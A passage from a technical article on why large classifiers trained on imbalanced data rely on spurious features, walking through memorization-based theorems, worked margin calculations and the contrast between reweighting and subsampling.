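Neither description of the limit includes example weights. The boundary with the largest margin depends only on where the training points lie, as Byrd and Lipton noted in their study of weighting. Counting a waterbird on land 62 times doesn't move the boundary, so reweighting and ERM should lead to the same classifier.

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved that gradient descent on a linear classifier with separable data converges to the same direction, at the same $1/\log t$ rate, for any fixed positive weights. The weights affect only how close it is to that direction after a given number of steps. It gets closer in the same number of steps when the large weights are on the examples that will end up nearest the boundary.

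Sagawa and colleagues used a version of the result that does not involve gradient descent. They added an L2 penalty to the reweighted loss and let its strength shrink to zero. A theorem that Rosset, Zhu and Hastie proved in 2004 implies that the direction of the solution again approaches the maximum-margin classifier, with or without reweighting. This version is closer to Sagawa and colleagues' simulation, which used a general-purpose solver and a penalty of $10^{-9}$.

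More elaborate weighting schemes seem to have the same problem. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that keep changing the example weights during training, including distributionally robust optimization, and shows that overparameterized models trained this way end up close to the ERM model. *Contextures* (2025) presents the linear case with more parameters than examples. Under its assumptions, all these methods converge to the same model parameters as ERM, though deleting examples would change the result.

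The independence from weighting is only approximate. Byrd and Lipton trained cat-and-dog classifiers with 17 class weightings and took a majority vote over nine random starts for each. On a typical test picture, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on the label, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random start. Voting removes some randomness, so the comparison slightly favors the first figure, but weighting clearly mattered little. But on Waterbirds, the 2019 robust method beat ERM by about 17 points on the worst group, although both fitted every training example. Either that network had not come close to its limit or it did not satisfy the theory's assumptions.

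The result also requires a loss with an exponential tail, such as the logistic loss. Weighting a group then only shifts the margin by a fixed amount, which becomes negligible as the margin grows. If the loss fell like $1/t$ instead, multiplying it by 62 would be equivalent to dividing the margin by 62, which never becomes negligible. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) proves that for losses with polynomial tails, the limit does depend on the weights.

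### What it costs to memorize an example

Since training tends towards the smallest norm, the next step is to work out how much each memorized example adds to it. The noise part of the smallest-norm separator is a combination of the training examples' own noise vectors,

$$w_{\text{noise}} = \sum_i \alpha^{(i)} x^{(i)}_{\text{noise}},$$

because any component at right angles to all of them would lengthen the weight vector without improving a single margin. Sagawa and colleagues say that a model memorizes example $i$ if its coefficient is large, specifically if

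$$|\alpha^{(i)}| \geq \frac{\gamma^2}{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}$$

for some constant $\gamma$. A coefficient of this size changes the example's own score by about $\gamma^2$. Their proof uses $\gamma^2 = 0.9$, so an example counts as memorized if its noise vector supplies at least 0.9 of the required margin of 1.

This definition replaces the informal one from the image experiments. It also fits the ordinary meaning of "memorization" fairly well, because a noise vector belongs to one example and doesn't help with any other.

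Because the noise vectors are nearly at right angles, their contributions to the squared norm simply add up:

$$\|w_{\text{noise}}\|_2^2 \approx \sigma^2_{\text{noise}} \sum_i \left(\alpha^{(i)}\right)^2.$$

Each memorized example adds at least about $\gamma^4/\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$ to the size of the weights, so training that favors small weights also favors memorizing fewer examples.

Sagawa and colleagues then compared two kinds of separator. Proposition 1 is about separators that use the spurious feature but not the core feature. With high probability, one of them satisfies

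$$\|w^{\text{use-spu}}\|_2^2 \leq \gamma_1^2 + \frac{\gamma_2\, n_{\text{min}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}},$$

where $n_{\text{min}}$ is the number of minority examples and $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ are constants. The proof builds this separator explicitly. The spurious feature has so little noise that its value stays within 0.2 of the attribute in every training example. A spurious weight of 1.3125 therefore gives each majority example a margin of at least $0.8 \times 1.3125 = 1.05$, which is enough without any memorization. The same weight can push a minority example as far as $1.2 \times 1.3125 = 1.575$ to the wrong side. Its noise vector has to make up for that and supply the required margin of 1 as well, and a coefficient of $2.61/\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$ is enough. Each minority example then adds about $2.61^2 \approx 6.8$ to the squared norm, divided by $\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$.

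Proposition 2 covers every separator that uses the core feature but not the spurious one. With high probability, all of them satisfy

$$\|w^{\text{use-core}}\|_2^2 \geq \frac{\gamma_3\, n}{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}},$$

where $n$ is the total number of training examples and $\gamma_3$ is another constant. With a core variance of 1, about 16% of examples have a core feature with the wrong sign. A larger core weight only pushes these examples further to the wrong side, so the model has to memorize them whatever core weight it uses. They occur in every group, which is why the bound grows with $n$ and not with $n_{\text{min}}$.

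The separator that uses the spurious feature therefore has the smaller norm when the minority is small enough. With $\gamma^2 = 0.9$, memorizing 16% of all examples adds at least about $0.13\,n$ to the squared norm, compared with $6.8\,n_{\text{min}}$ for the spurious separator in Proposition 1 (both divided by $\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$). These bounds guarantee that the spurious separator has the smaller norm only when the minority makes up less than about 2% of the data. They are deliberately loose, and the spurious separator can still have the smaller norm when the minority share is much larger.

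### Theorem 1

The main result puts these pieces together. Suppose that the data meet the following conditions:

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| $p_{\text{maj}} \geq 1 - \frac{1}{2001}$ | At least 2,000 majority examples for each minority example |
| $n_{\text{min}} \geq 100$ | At least 100 minority examples, and so at least 200,000 majority examples |
| $\sigma^2_{\text{core}} \geq 1$ | A core feature that has the wrong sign in at least 16% of examples |
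| $\sigma^2_{\text{spu}} \leq \frac{1}{16 \log(100\, n_{\text{maj}})}$ | An almost noiseless spurious feature, with a variance of at most 0.0037 if there are 200,000 majority examples |
| $\sigma^2_{\text{noise}} \leq \frac{n_{\text{maj}}}{600^2}$ | Noise vectors that are not too long, with a squared length of at most about 0.56 in the same case |

Then there is some $N_0$ such that for every $N > N_0$, with high probability over the training data,

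$$\mathrm{Err}_{\text{wg}}(\hat{w}^{\text{mm}}) \geq \frac{2}{3}.$$

The limit on $\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$ is needed because memorizing an example takes a smaller weight norm as the noise vectors get longer. If they were long enough, the smallest-norm separator could memorize the whole training set and make little use of either feature.

The theorem also covers the contrasting case of a model with no noise features ($N = 0$), which can't memorize anything. If the majority fraction is exactly $1 - \frac{1}{2001}$, the core variance is 1 and the spurious feature is noiseless, the reweighted model's worst-group error is below 1/4 as both groups grow without limit. With unlimited data, the reweighted loss is minimized at $w_{\text{core}} = 2/\sigma^2_{\text{core}}$ and $w_{\text{spu}} = 0$, which gives the best possible worst-group error of 16%.

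Both halves of the theorem apply to the reweighted objective, so the number of noise features accounts for the difference. The theorem therefore shows one way the effect seen in the image experiments can occur. It is a much weaker guide to when to expect the effect in practice, because it assumes 2,000 majority examples for each minority example, while Waterbirds has about 19 and the baseline simulation has 9.

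The proof requires an even less realistic number of noise features, $N$. The dot product of any two noise vectors must be below $\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}/n^6$. Since a typical dot product is about $\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}/\sqrt{N}$, $N$ must be on the order of $n^{12}$, or more than $10^{63}$ for 200,000 examples. The researchers did not try to find the smallest sufficient $N$, and their numerical comparison with the simulation suggests that far fewer noise features are enough.

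### Solutions that use both features

The two propositions compare only extreme cases, so they don't rule out a smallest-norm separator that uses some of the spurious feature to fit the majority and enough of the core feature to do well on the minority. The full proof rules this out under the theorem's conditions.

It begins with an upper limit on memorization. The separator from Proposition 1 has a squared norm of about $6.8\,n_{\text{min}}/\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$, and the smallest-norm separator can't have a larger one. Each majority example that it memorizes uses up at least $0.81/\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$ of that total. The share of the majority that it memorizes is therefore at most about

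$$\frac{6.8}{0.81} \cdot \frac{n_{\text{min}}}{n_{\text{maj}}} \approx 8.4 \cdot \frac{n_{\text{min}}}{n_{\text{maj}}},$$

which is below 1/200 when the majority is 2,000 times as large as the minority.

The proof then links this share to the worst-group error. Leaving out some very small constants, and writing $\tau = \sqrt{w_{\text{core}}^2 \sigma^2_{\text{core}} + w_{\text{spu}}^2 \sigma^2_{\text{spu}}}$ for the noise in the score that comes from the two features, Proposition 3 in the appendix gives two lower bounds:

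$$\mathrm{Err}_{\text{wg}} \geq \Phi\!\left(\frac{w_{\text{spu}} - w_{\text{core}}}{\tau}\right), \qquad \delta_{\text{maj}} \geq \Phi\!\left(\frac{1 - \gamma^2 - w_{\text{spu}} - w_{\text{core}}}{\tau}\right).$$

Here $\delta_{\text{maj}}$ is the share of the majority that the model memorizes, and $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. A larger spurious weight raises the first bound, because the spurious feature predicts the wrong label in the minority, and lowers the second, because the feature predicts the right label in the majority. A model can therefore avoid high minority error only by memorizing more of the majority.

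Adding the two arguments of $\Phi$ makes the spurious weight cancel in the numerator and leaves

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{Err}_{\text{wg}}) + \Phi^{-1}(\delta_{\text{maj}}) \geq \frac{1 - \gamma^2 - 2 w_{\text{core}}}{\tau} \geq -\frac{2}{\sigma_{\text{core}}} \geq -2.$$

Since $\delta_{\text{maj}}$ is at most 1/200, or 0.006 after allowing for the small constants, $\Phi^{-1}(\delta_{\text{maj}})$ is at most about −2.51. The other term must then be at least 0.51, which means an error of more than two thirds. This holds for any mixture of the two features.

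These steps also show why the theorem requires such an extreme imbalance. With 9 majority examples for each minority example, the limit on memorization would be $8.4/9$, or 93%, of the majority, so the model could memorize enough to do well on every group. By the same arithmetic, the proof guarantees an error above one half only when the ratio is at least roughly 400 to 1.

### A worked example at ordinary ratios

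An idealised calculation can show what the smallest-norm separator does in a case closer to the simulation. There are 3,000 training examples, the core variance is 1, the spurious feature has no noise, and the noise vectors are exactly orthogonal and have length 1, so $\sigma^2_{\text{noise}} = 1$. The majority fraction is $p$, and the training examples are assumed to follow their expected distribution exactly.

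The required margin is 1. The shortfall of an example is the part of it that the core and spurious features do not supply:

$$s_i = \max\!\left(0,\; 1 - y^{(i)}\left(w_{\text{core}}\, x^{(i)}_{\text{core}} + w_{\text{spu}}\, x^{(i)}_{\text{spu}}\right)\right).$$

The example's own noise vector has to supply the rest, which takes a coefficient of size $s_i$ and adds $s_i^2$ to the squared norm. The total is

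$$\|w\|_2^2 = w_{\text{core}}^2 + w_{\text{spu}}^2 + \sum_i s_i^2.$$

Jaggi (2013), in *An Equivalence between the Lasso and Support Vector Machines*, states this relationship in general form. A maximum-margin classifier that can violate margins, with a penalty proportional to the squared violation, is equivalent to one that must satisfy every margin but has an extra coordinate for each example that no other example uses. The noise vectors act as these extra coordinates.

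With 3,000 examples, the sum of squared shortfalls is in the hundreds, while the first two terms come to less than about 1. We can ignore those two terms, so the best separator is the one with the smallest mean squared shortfall.

If the model uses only the spurious feature, with weight $w$, each majority example has a shortfall of $1 - w$ and each minority example one of $1 + w$. The mean squared shortfall is

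$$p(1-w)^2 + (1-p)(1+w)^2,$$

which is smallest at $w = 2p - 1$, where it equals $4p(1-p)$. At $p = 0.9$ the weight is 0.8 and the cost is 0.36 per example, or 1,080 in total. The 300 minority examples account for 972 of this, and the 2,700 majority examples, each 0.2 short of the required margin, account for the other 108.

If the model uses only the core feature, the margin before any memorization is $w(1+z)$, where $z$ is a standard normal variable. The mean squared shortfall is then

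$$\left((1-w)^2 + w^2\right)\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{1-w}{w}\right) + w(1-w)\,\varphi\!\left(\tfrac{1-w}{w}\right),$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. The minimum is about 0.46, at a weight of about 0.68, and it doesn't depend on $p$. The spurious feature alone is cheaper when $4p(1-p)$ is below 0.46, which happens once $p$ exceeds about 0.87.

A model that uses both features does better than either. At $p = 0.9$, the minimum lies near a core weight of 0.56 and a spurious weight of 0.68, with a cost of about 0.22:

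| Features used | Core weight | Spurious weight | Mean squared shortfall | Training examples on the wrong side before memorization | Minority test error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Spurious only | 0 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 300 | 100% |
| Core only | 0.68 | 0 | 0.46 | 476 | 16% |
| Both | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.22 | 212 | 58% |

For a new minority example with label 1, the score of the mixed model is $0.56(1+z) - 0.68$, because the memorized noise vectors contribute almost nothing when $N$ is large. The score is negative when $z$ is below $0.68/0.56 - 1 \approx 0.21$, so the error on new minority examples is $\Phi(0.21)$, or about 58%, compared with about 1% on new majority examples.

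The calculated minority error of 58% is close to the simulation's plateau of about 55%. An exact match would be surprising, since the simulation used random ReLU features and a finite training sample. The calculation shows that the preference for small weights can produce errors this large at a ratio of 9 to 1, where the theorem gives no guarantee.

### Squared shortfall and the number of memorized examples

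In this calculation, training minimizes the sum of squared shortfalls, which only approximates memorizing as few examples as possible. Consider the separator that uses only the spurious feature. With a weight of 1 on that feature, every majority example reaches the required margin, and only the 300 minority examples need help from their noise vectors. The average squared shortfall is 0.40. Lowering the weight to 0.8 means that all 3,000 examples need some help, but the average falls to 0.36 because many small shortfalls add less to the sum of squares than a few large ones.

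Which feature requires less memorization can also depend on whether we count misclassified examples or use the norm, which depends on squared shortfalls. At a majority fraction of 0.85, the spurious feature alone misclassifies 450 training examples and the core feature alone misclassifies 476, so the spurious feature requires less memorization by count. The mean squared shortfall is 0.51 for the spurious feature and 0.46 for the core feature, so the core feature requires less by norm.

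For mixtures of the two features, the count is a good guide at moderate ratios. The following table compares the minority error of two mixtures, the one with the smallest squared shortfall and the one that makes the fewest training mistakes before memorization.

| Majority fraction | Core weight | Spurious weight | Minority error, smallest squared shortfall | Minority error, fewest mistakes |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
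| 0.5 | 0.68 | 0 | 16% | 16% |
| 0.7 | 0.66 | 0.28 | 28% | 28% |
| 0.9 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 58% | 54% |
| 0.99 | 0.21 | 0.99 | above 99% | 90% |

The two criteria give different results when the majority fraction is 0.99. An example on the correct side of the boundary still incurs a penalty if its margin is below 1, and noise in the core feature spreads out the majority's margins. With 2,970 majority examples and only 30 minority ones, lowering the core weight reduces the majority's total penalty by more than it raises the minority's, even once it increases the number of mistakes. The smallest-norm separator therefore ignores the core feature almost completely.

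The squared shortfall also explains why changing the required margins can succeed where reweighting fails. Suppose minority examples need a margin of 9 instead of 1, at a majority fraction of 0.9. For a model that uses only the spurious feature, the average squared shortfall becomes $0.9(1-w)^2 + 0.1(9+w)^2$, which is smallest at $w = 0$, so using the feature no longer reduces it. The loss that Behnia and colleagues analyzed has this effect. It multiplies each score inside the exponential by a factor roughly proportional to the size of the example's group, and a sufficiently large linear model then fits each example with a margin inversely proportional to that factor. They also proved that only adding a constant to the scores can leave the worst-group error high, as expected, since the constant matters less as margins grow.

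Noise in the core feature is only one possible reason using it might take larger weights. Sagawa and colleagues point out that an accurate but complicated rule could itself have a large norm. A preference for small weights could then lead the model to rely on the spurious feature even if the core features left very few examples to memorize.

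## Is memorization itself to blame, or only noisy core features?

In both the simulation and the linear model, the core feature indicates the wrong label in about 16% of examples. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, objected that this makes the failure too easy to explain. When the core feature is noisy, the spurious feature supplies information that the core feature lacks, so any classifier that maximizes accuracy will use it, even if it cannot memorize examples. But in photographs, a bird's shape practically determines whether it is a waterbird. Networks still rely on the background, even though it adds no information when the bird is clearly visible.

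### Failure with a perfect core feature

Removing the noise from the core feature can eliminate poor worst-group accuracy. Suppose the core feature equals the label, 1 or −1, and the spurious feature equals the attribute. The data then consist of four distinct points, one for each group. Any weight on the spurious feature raises the majority's margin and lowers the minority's by the same amount, so the core weight must grow to compensate. The smallest-norm separator therefore ignores the spurious feature, however rare the minority is.

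Nagarajan and colleagues nevertheless found the failure in data with fully informative core features. They divided the MNIST handwritten digits into two classes of five digits each. They converted each picture into enough random ReLU features for a linear classifier to separate the classes perfectly, then added one number to imitate a background color. The number's sign usually matched the class in training but never matched it in testing. The maximum-margin classifier's test accuracy fell as the correlation in training grew stronger.

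Their explanation is that fitting more examples with the core features takes larger weights. Let $w_{\text{all}}$ be the smallest weight vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1 using only the core features, and let $w_{\text{min}}$ be the smallest one that does so for the minority alone. In their digit data, the norm of the smallest such vector grew with the number of examples, so $w_{\text{min}}$ was much shorter than $w_{\text{all}}$. A modest weight on the spurious feature can fit the majority, leaving the core features to fit only the minority.

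Writing $r = \|w_{\text{min}}\|/\|w_{\text{all}}\|$, they proved that if the spurious feature takes the values 1 and −1, its weight in the maximum-margin classifier satisfies

$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\leq\; w_{\text{spu}} \;\leq\; \frac{1}{r} - 1.$$

If $r$ is 1/16, the weight is at least 0.5, and reversing the spurious feature lowers an example's margin by at least 1. As the groups become balanced, $r$ approaches 1 and the upper bound approaches zero.

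Nagarajan and colleagues observed that the norm grows but did not explain why, though they suspected that larger samples contain more rare and difficult examples. If so, their account is closer to the memorization hypothesis than it first appears, because a badly written digit that needs extra weight of its own is much like an example the model has to memorize. Sagawa and colleagues had conceded that their assumption about noise "need not always apply".

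The digit experiment can't show whether memorization is necessary, because the same random features describe both the shape of a digit and the peculiarities of each picture. Separating the two requires data in which the peculiarities can be removed.

### The same data with and without example-specific noise

Bayat and colleagues built such data. Their inputs have the form

$$x = [x_{\text{core}},\; \gamma\, x_{\text{spu}},\; x_{\text{noise}}],$$

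with $d$ noise features, each of variance $\sigma_\epsilon^2$. In their main example, the majority fraction is 0.9 and the core feature is fully informative. The factor $\gamma = 5$ makes the spurious feature larger, so training picks it up sooner.

The spurious feature takes a large lead in the first step of gradient descent. Starting from zero, each weight moves in proportion to the average product of its feature and the label. This average is 1 for the core feature and $5 \times (0.9 - 0.1) = 4$ for the spurious one. Because the spurious feature is also five times as large, its contribution to the score grows by 20 units when the core feature's grows by 1. Together, the two features raise the score of the correct label by 21 units for a majority example and lower it by 19 for a minority one. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) includes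 a proof that a spurious feature gains a similar early lead when it is both frequent and stronger than the core feature.

Without example-specific noise, the spurious feature's lead over the core feature doesn't last. Once the model fits the majority examples, they have little loss left and hardly affect the weights. The minority examples still have a high loss, so they come to dominate the gradient, which lowers the spurious weight and raises the core weight until the core feature outweighs the spurious one. The model then classifies the minority training examples correctly. It also classifies new minority examples correctly, because they have the same core feature.

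With example-specific noise, training begins in the same way, but the model can also fit each minority example through its noise vector. Once it has fit enough of them this way, their loss approaches zero, and so does the training signal to use the core feature. The model reaches zero training error while still relying on the spurious feature, and it fails on new minority examples, whose noise it has never seen.

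Bayat and colleagues found the same contrast when they added a second spurious feature. The model did no better than chance on the smallest groups when there was noise, but generalized well to them without it.

This is better evidence about causes than comparing small and large networks, because only the opportunity to memorize changes, while the imbalance, the spurious feature and the core feature stay the same. In this model, memorization is a cause of the failure. It is not sufficient by itself, since memorizing did no net harm in Sagawa and colleagues' simulation once they removed the spurious signal.

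Without noise, however, the correction can be very slow. Nagarajan and colleagues trained a linear classifier by gradient descent on the four-point data, where there is nothing to memorize, and its reliance on the spurious feature seemed to level off well above zero. They proved that the ratio of the spurious feature's contribution to the core feature's shrinks only like $1/\log t$ with training time $t$, and more slowly when the spurious correlation is stronger.

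Reliance on the spurious feature declines slowly because the core contribution grows only logarithmically. Under an exponential loss, the majority and minority gradients on the spurious contribution cancel when it reaches $\tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the majority fraction. This is about 1.1 when $p = 0.9$. Minority examples are then classified correctly once the core contribution passes 1.1, and new minority examples are identical to the old ones. The remaining reliance does harm only if the spurious feature becomes stronger at test time, so it can't explain perfect training accuracy combined with poor test accuracy on the same group.

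Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of each training picture, one with a spurious feature that agreed with the label and one with a feature that disagreed. They duplicated the agreeing copies until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates don't change the maximum-margin classifier, but neural networks trained on the unbalanced set were more vulnerable to changes in the spurious feature. Memorization is therefore not the only way an imbalance can increase reliance on a spurious feature.

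### What Theorem 2.2 assumes

Bayat and colleagues state their result formally as Theorem 2.2. It concerns a linear classifier trained using ERM with weight decay, an L2 penalty of strength $\lambda$. The number of examples $n$ goes to infinity and $\lambda$ goes to zero, but slowly enough that $\lambda\sqrt{n}$ still goes to infinity. The majority fraction must exceed 0.501. According to the theorem, the classifier then fits every training example, and its predictions on new examples depend on the noise:

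| Example-specific noise | Further conditions | Prediction on new examples |
|---|---|---|
| $\sigma_\epsilon \to 0$ | None | The label $y$ |
| $\sigma_\epsilon$ stays above a positive constant | $d \gg \log n$ and $\gamma \gg \sigma_\epsilon\sqrt{d/m}$, where $m$ is the number of majority examples | The spurious attribute $a$ |

The setup allows noise in the core feature, but the proof in the appendix sets the core feature equal to the label and the spurious feature equal to the attribute. Because the core feature is then noise-free, the theorem addresses the objection directly but does not cover the noisier data of the 2020 simulation.

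The proof analyzes the minimum of the penalized loss, which does not depend on the route training takes, so it also does not address the order in which the model learns the features. In the proof, a large $\gamma$ matters because a small weight on an enlarged feature is enough to change the score. The claim that the spurious feature's early lead stops further learning rests on the simulated training runs.

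The last step of the proof relies on a theorem from Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. That theorem covers maximum-margin classifiers on data with a perfect core feature, an enlarged spurious feature and standard normal noise. If there are $k$ exceptions, it requires

$$k < \frac{n}{10}, \qquad d \geq C_1\, k \log(3n), \qquad \gamma > C_2 \sqrt{d/k},$$

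for some constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ and a large enough $n$. With high probability, the spurious feature then contributes more to the score than the core feature, and accuracy on new exceptions is at most 50%.

These conditions are stricter than those of Theorem 2.2. They limit the exceptions to less than a tenth of the data, whereas a majority fraction of 0.501 allows almost half. More importantly, the number of noise features has to grow with the number of exceptions, but Bayat and colleagues' condition $d \gg \log n$ omits the factor $k$.

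The omission matters because the stated conditions can hold even when the classifier can't memorize the exceptions. At the minimum of the penalized loss, the coefficient on each example's noise vector is at most $1/(n\lambda)$. Suppose there are a million training examples, a weight decay of 0.01 and 1,000 noise features with variance 1. These values fit the stated conditions, since $\lambda\sqrt{n}$ is 10 and $\log n$ is about 14. But an example's own noise can then change its score by at most about $1{,}000/10{,}000 = 0.1$. That is far too little to memorize 100,000 exceptions, so the classifier would have to fit them with the core feature. The second half of Theorem 2.2 is therefore too broad as stated, and Puli and colleagues' theorem supports the same conclusion more firmly.

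### When memorizing costs less than using the core feature

The missing factor points to a real difference between noisy and perfect core features. With a noisy core feature, relying on either the core or the spurious feature requires a larger weight norm as the training set grows. A perfect core feature needs a weight of only 1 to give every example the required margin, whatever the size of the training set, while memorizing exceptions still requires a larger norm as their number grows.

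The calculation from the previous section can be adapted to show where the balance lies. Suppose again that the noise vectors are at right angles, with squared length $\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$ (which is $d\,\sigma_\epsilon^2$ here), and that $\gamma$ is so large that the spurious weight costs almost nothing. If the core feature supplies $c$ of the required margin of 1, the spurious feature and the noise have to supply the other $1 - c$. The spurious feature alone leaves a mean squared shortfall of $4p(1-p)$, which now shrinks by a factor of $(1-c)^2$. The squared norm is therefore about

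$$c^2 + \frac{4p(1-p)\,n}{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}\,(1-c)^2.$$

With 3,000 examples and a majority fraction of 0.9, there are 300 exceptions, and the minimum depends on the length of the noise vectors as follows:

| $\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$ | Contribution of core feature | Contribution of spurious feature | New minority examples |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 1 | 0.999 | 0.001 | Correct |
| 100 | 0.92 | 0.07 | Correct |
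| 1,000 | 0.52 | 0.38 | Correct |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.72 | Wrong |

The spurious feature outweighs the core feature when $\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$ exceeds about 1,350, or 4.5 times the number of exceptions. The first row has the same noise length as the earlier worked example, in which a noisy core feature led to a minority error of 58%. With a perfect core feature, the error disappears. The failure in that example therefore required a noisy core feature, but this isn't true in general. If the noise vectors are long enough, the model can memorize examples with such small weights that it relies on the spurious feature instead of even a perfect core feature.

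Puli and colleagues observed this kind of failure in a model with fewer weights than training examples. They trained a linear classifier with 300 weights on 1,000 examples, with a spurious feature ten times as large as the core feature and a majority fraction of 0.9. It classified all the training examples correctly, but its accuracy on new examples was about 90% for the majority and 30% for the exceptions. Training for 50,000 epochs did not fix this. The calculation would require about 450 noise features for 100 exceptions, and this model had 298. But 1,000 vectors in 298 dimensions can't all be at right angles, so the calculation is only a rough guide here.

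The model therefore needs only enough spare dimensions to memorize the exceptions, not enough to fit arbitrary labels for the whole training set.

Puli and colleagues also showed that the preference for large margins contributes to the failure. It allows the majority to have large margins while the exceptions barely reach the required minimum. If all margins must instead be equal and there are more examples than weights, the only solution in their setup uses the core feature alone. They designed loss functions that penalize margins above a threshold, and these reduced reliance on spurious features in several image and text tasks. A model can therefore fit all its training data without neglecting the core feature, even when noise is available for memorizing.

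### Learning a rule while memorizing exceptions

A model can also memorize training examples and still learn the general pattern. Bayat and colleagues give an example in which a model fits a curve to noisy measurements using one core feature and many example-specific ones. When the example-specific features had a standard deviation of 0.0001, the model learned the true curve and added a sharp spike at each training point. When the standard deviation was ten times as large, it learned only part of the curve and relied on the example-specific features for much of the rest.

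Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, analyzed a case in which memorizing is part of the task. Each input is a random vector of $d$ independent normal variables. With probability $1 - \varepsilon$, its label follows a rule, the sign of $w_\star \cdot x$ for a fixed hidden vector $w_\star$. Otherwise the label, which they call a fact, is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The model has to reproduce the facts for the training inputs and apply the rule to new inputs, but the training data doesn't mark which labels are facts.

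A linear classifier that uses the inputs directly can't learn both the rule and the facts well. It gets about half of the facts wrong when its weights match the rule, and changing the weights to fit the facts distorts the rule. Farné and colleagues found no regularization strength at which both errors were reasonably low.

Kernel methods, which predict by comparing a new input with each training input, can avoid much of this conflict. They correspond to random-feature models with an unlimited number of features. For the purposes of this analysis, the comparison can take the form

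$$K(s) = \mu_1^2\, s + \mu_\star^2\, s^2,$$

where $s$ measures the similarity of two inputs. An input has a similarity of 1 to itself, but two different inputs typically have a similarity of only about $1/\sqrt{d}$. The squared term is then about $1/d$, which is negligible in high dimensions. It therefore acts almost like a private feature for each training example, much as the noise vectors do in the linear model of Sagawa and colleagues. The first term carries the rule, and the second makes it possible to memorize the facts.

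The balance between the two terms is important here too. For a squared-error loss, Farné and colleagues derived the best ratio,

$$\frac{\mu_\star^2}{\mu_1^2} = \frac{\pi}{2(1-\varepsilon)^2} - 1,$$

which is about 0.94 when a tenth of the labels are facts. At this ratio, a model with almost no regularization memorizes every fact and also applies the rule as well as any kernel in their analysis can with that loss. With about 2.2 training examples per input dimension, its error on new inputs is 20.8%, compared with 20.1% for the best possible method. If the private term is larger, the model still memorizes everything but learns the rule less well. If it is smaller, the model needs regularization to learn the rule as well as possible, and then it forgets some of the facts.

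They found a similar result in networks that learn their own features. The networks had to learn a rule for telling cats from dogs in CIFAR-10 pictures and memorize random labels for 1,228 pictures of cars, out of 6,144 training pictures. After training each network, they froze its features and refitted the last layer with different amounts of regularization. With random, untrained features, the last layer that was best at telling new cats from dogs got many of the cars wrong. With features learned by a four-layer network, the best last layer still got every car right. But the cars may have been relatively easy to keep separate, since they look nothing like cats or dogs.

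These results contradict any general claim that memorizing exceptions prevents a network from learning a rule. They don't contradict Bayat and colleagues, because the two models make different assumptions about the exceptions. In the rules-and-facts model, the exceptions have random labels, so a network can only memorize them. A waterbird on land can instead be classified by the shape of the bird, which also works for the majority. The rules-and-facts model has no such second rule, and no enlarged feature that could make a network learn one rule sooner than another.

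The two models also differ in what counts as success. Farné and colleagues test their models only on new inputs whose labels follow the majority's rule. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, about 5% of training labels contradict that rule. In Waterbirds, the background contradicts the label in 240 training pictures, also about 5%. If the background were the rule and those 240 pictures were the facts, a network that learned the background and memorized the exceptions would succeed at both tasks, but it would misclassify every new waterbird on land.

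## Why does discarding majority examples help when upweighting the minority does not?

If a large model does not rely on the core feature because it would then have to memorize too many majority examples, discarding majority examples should help by leaving fewer to memorize. Upweighting the minority should not help, because a model that can fit every example tends towards the same maximum-margin classifier whatever the weights. Sagawa and colleagues tested this prediction in 2020 with subsampling, which discards training examples at random until every group is as small as the smallest one, then minimizes the average loss over the remaining examples.

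On Waterbirds, subsampling leaves 56 pictures in each group, so even landbirds on water, a minority group, are cut from 184. On CelebA, it leaves 1,387 pictures in each group, which is the number of pictures of blond men.

In the baseline simulation, the smallest groups have 150 examples each, so subsampling leaves 600 of the 3,000 examples. A rule that uses only the core features must then memorize about 95 examples, down from 476, while a rule that uses only the spurious features must still memorize 300. Upweighting leaves these counts at 476 and 300. Balanced groups also help in the smallest-norm calculation, where the solution puts no weight on the spurious feature and minority error falls from 58% to 16%.

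### The 2020 results

Sagawa and colleagues kept 3.4% of the training data for CelebA, 4.6% for Waterbirds and a reported 10% for the synthetic data, although four groups of 150 examples would be 20%. On all three datasets, larger models now did better on the worst group as well as on average. The models trained on these subsets matched or beat the best small models trained on all the data with reweighting.

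| CelebA model | Training data | Average test error | Worst-group test error |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Small, reweighted | All | 11.3% | 25.6% |
| Large, subsampled | 3.4% | 11.1% | 15.1% |
| Large, ERM | All | 4.6% | above 50% |

The last row shows that subsampling raises average error to more than twice that of a large network trained conventionally on all the pictures.

### Balance or memorization?

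These results fit the memorization hypothesis, but they fit others too. After subsampling, the spurious attribute agrees with the label only half the time. Any learner that relies on features that predict the label would then stop using that attribute, whether or not it could memorize exceptions. The contrast with reweighting shows that large models respond much more to which examples are present than to how heavily those examples are weighted, but it doesn't show that memorization is the reason.

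Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, tested the effect of group balance separately from the amount of data. They fine-tuned networks, then retrained only the last layer on held-out examples. They varied the size of the minority groups from 5% to 100% of that of the majority groups while keeping the total number of examples fixed. Retraining clearly improved worst-group accuracy only when the held-out set was better balanced than the original training set. MultiNLI was a partial exception, because accuracy there fell as the groups approached equal size.

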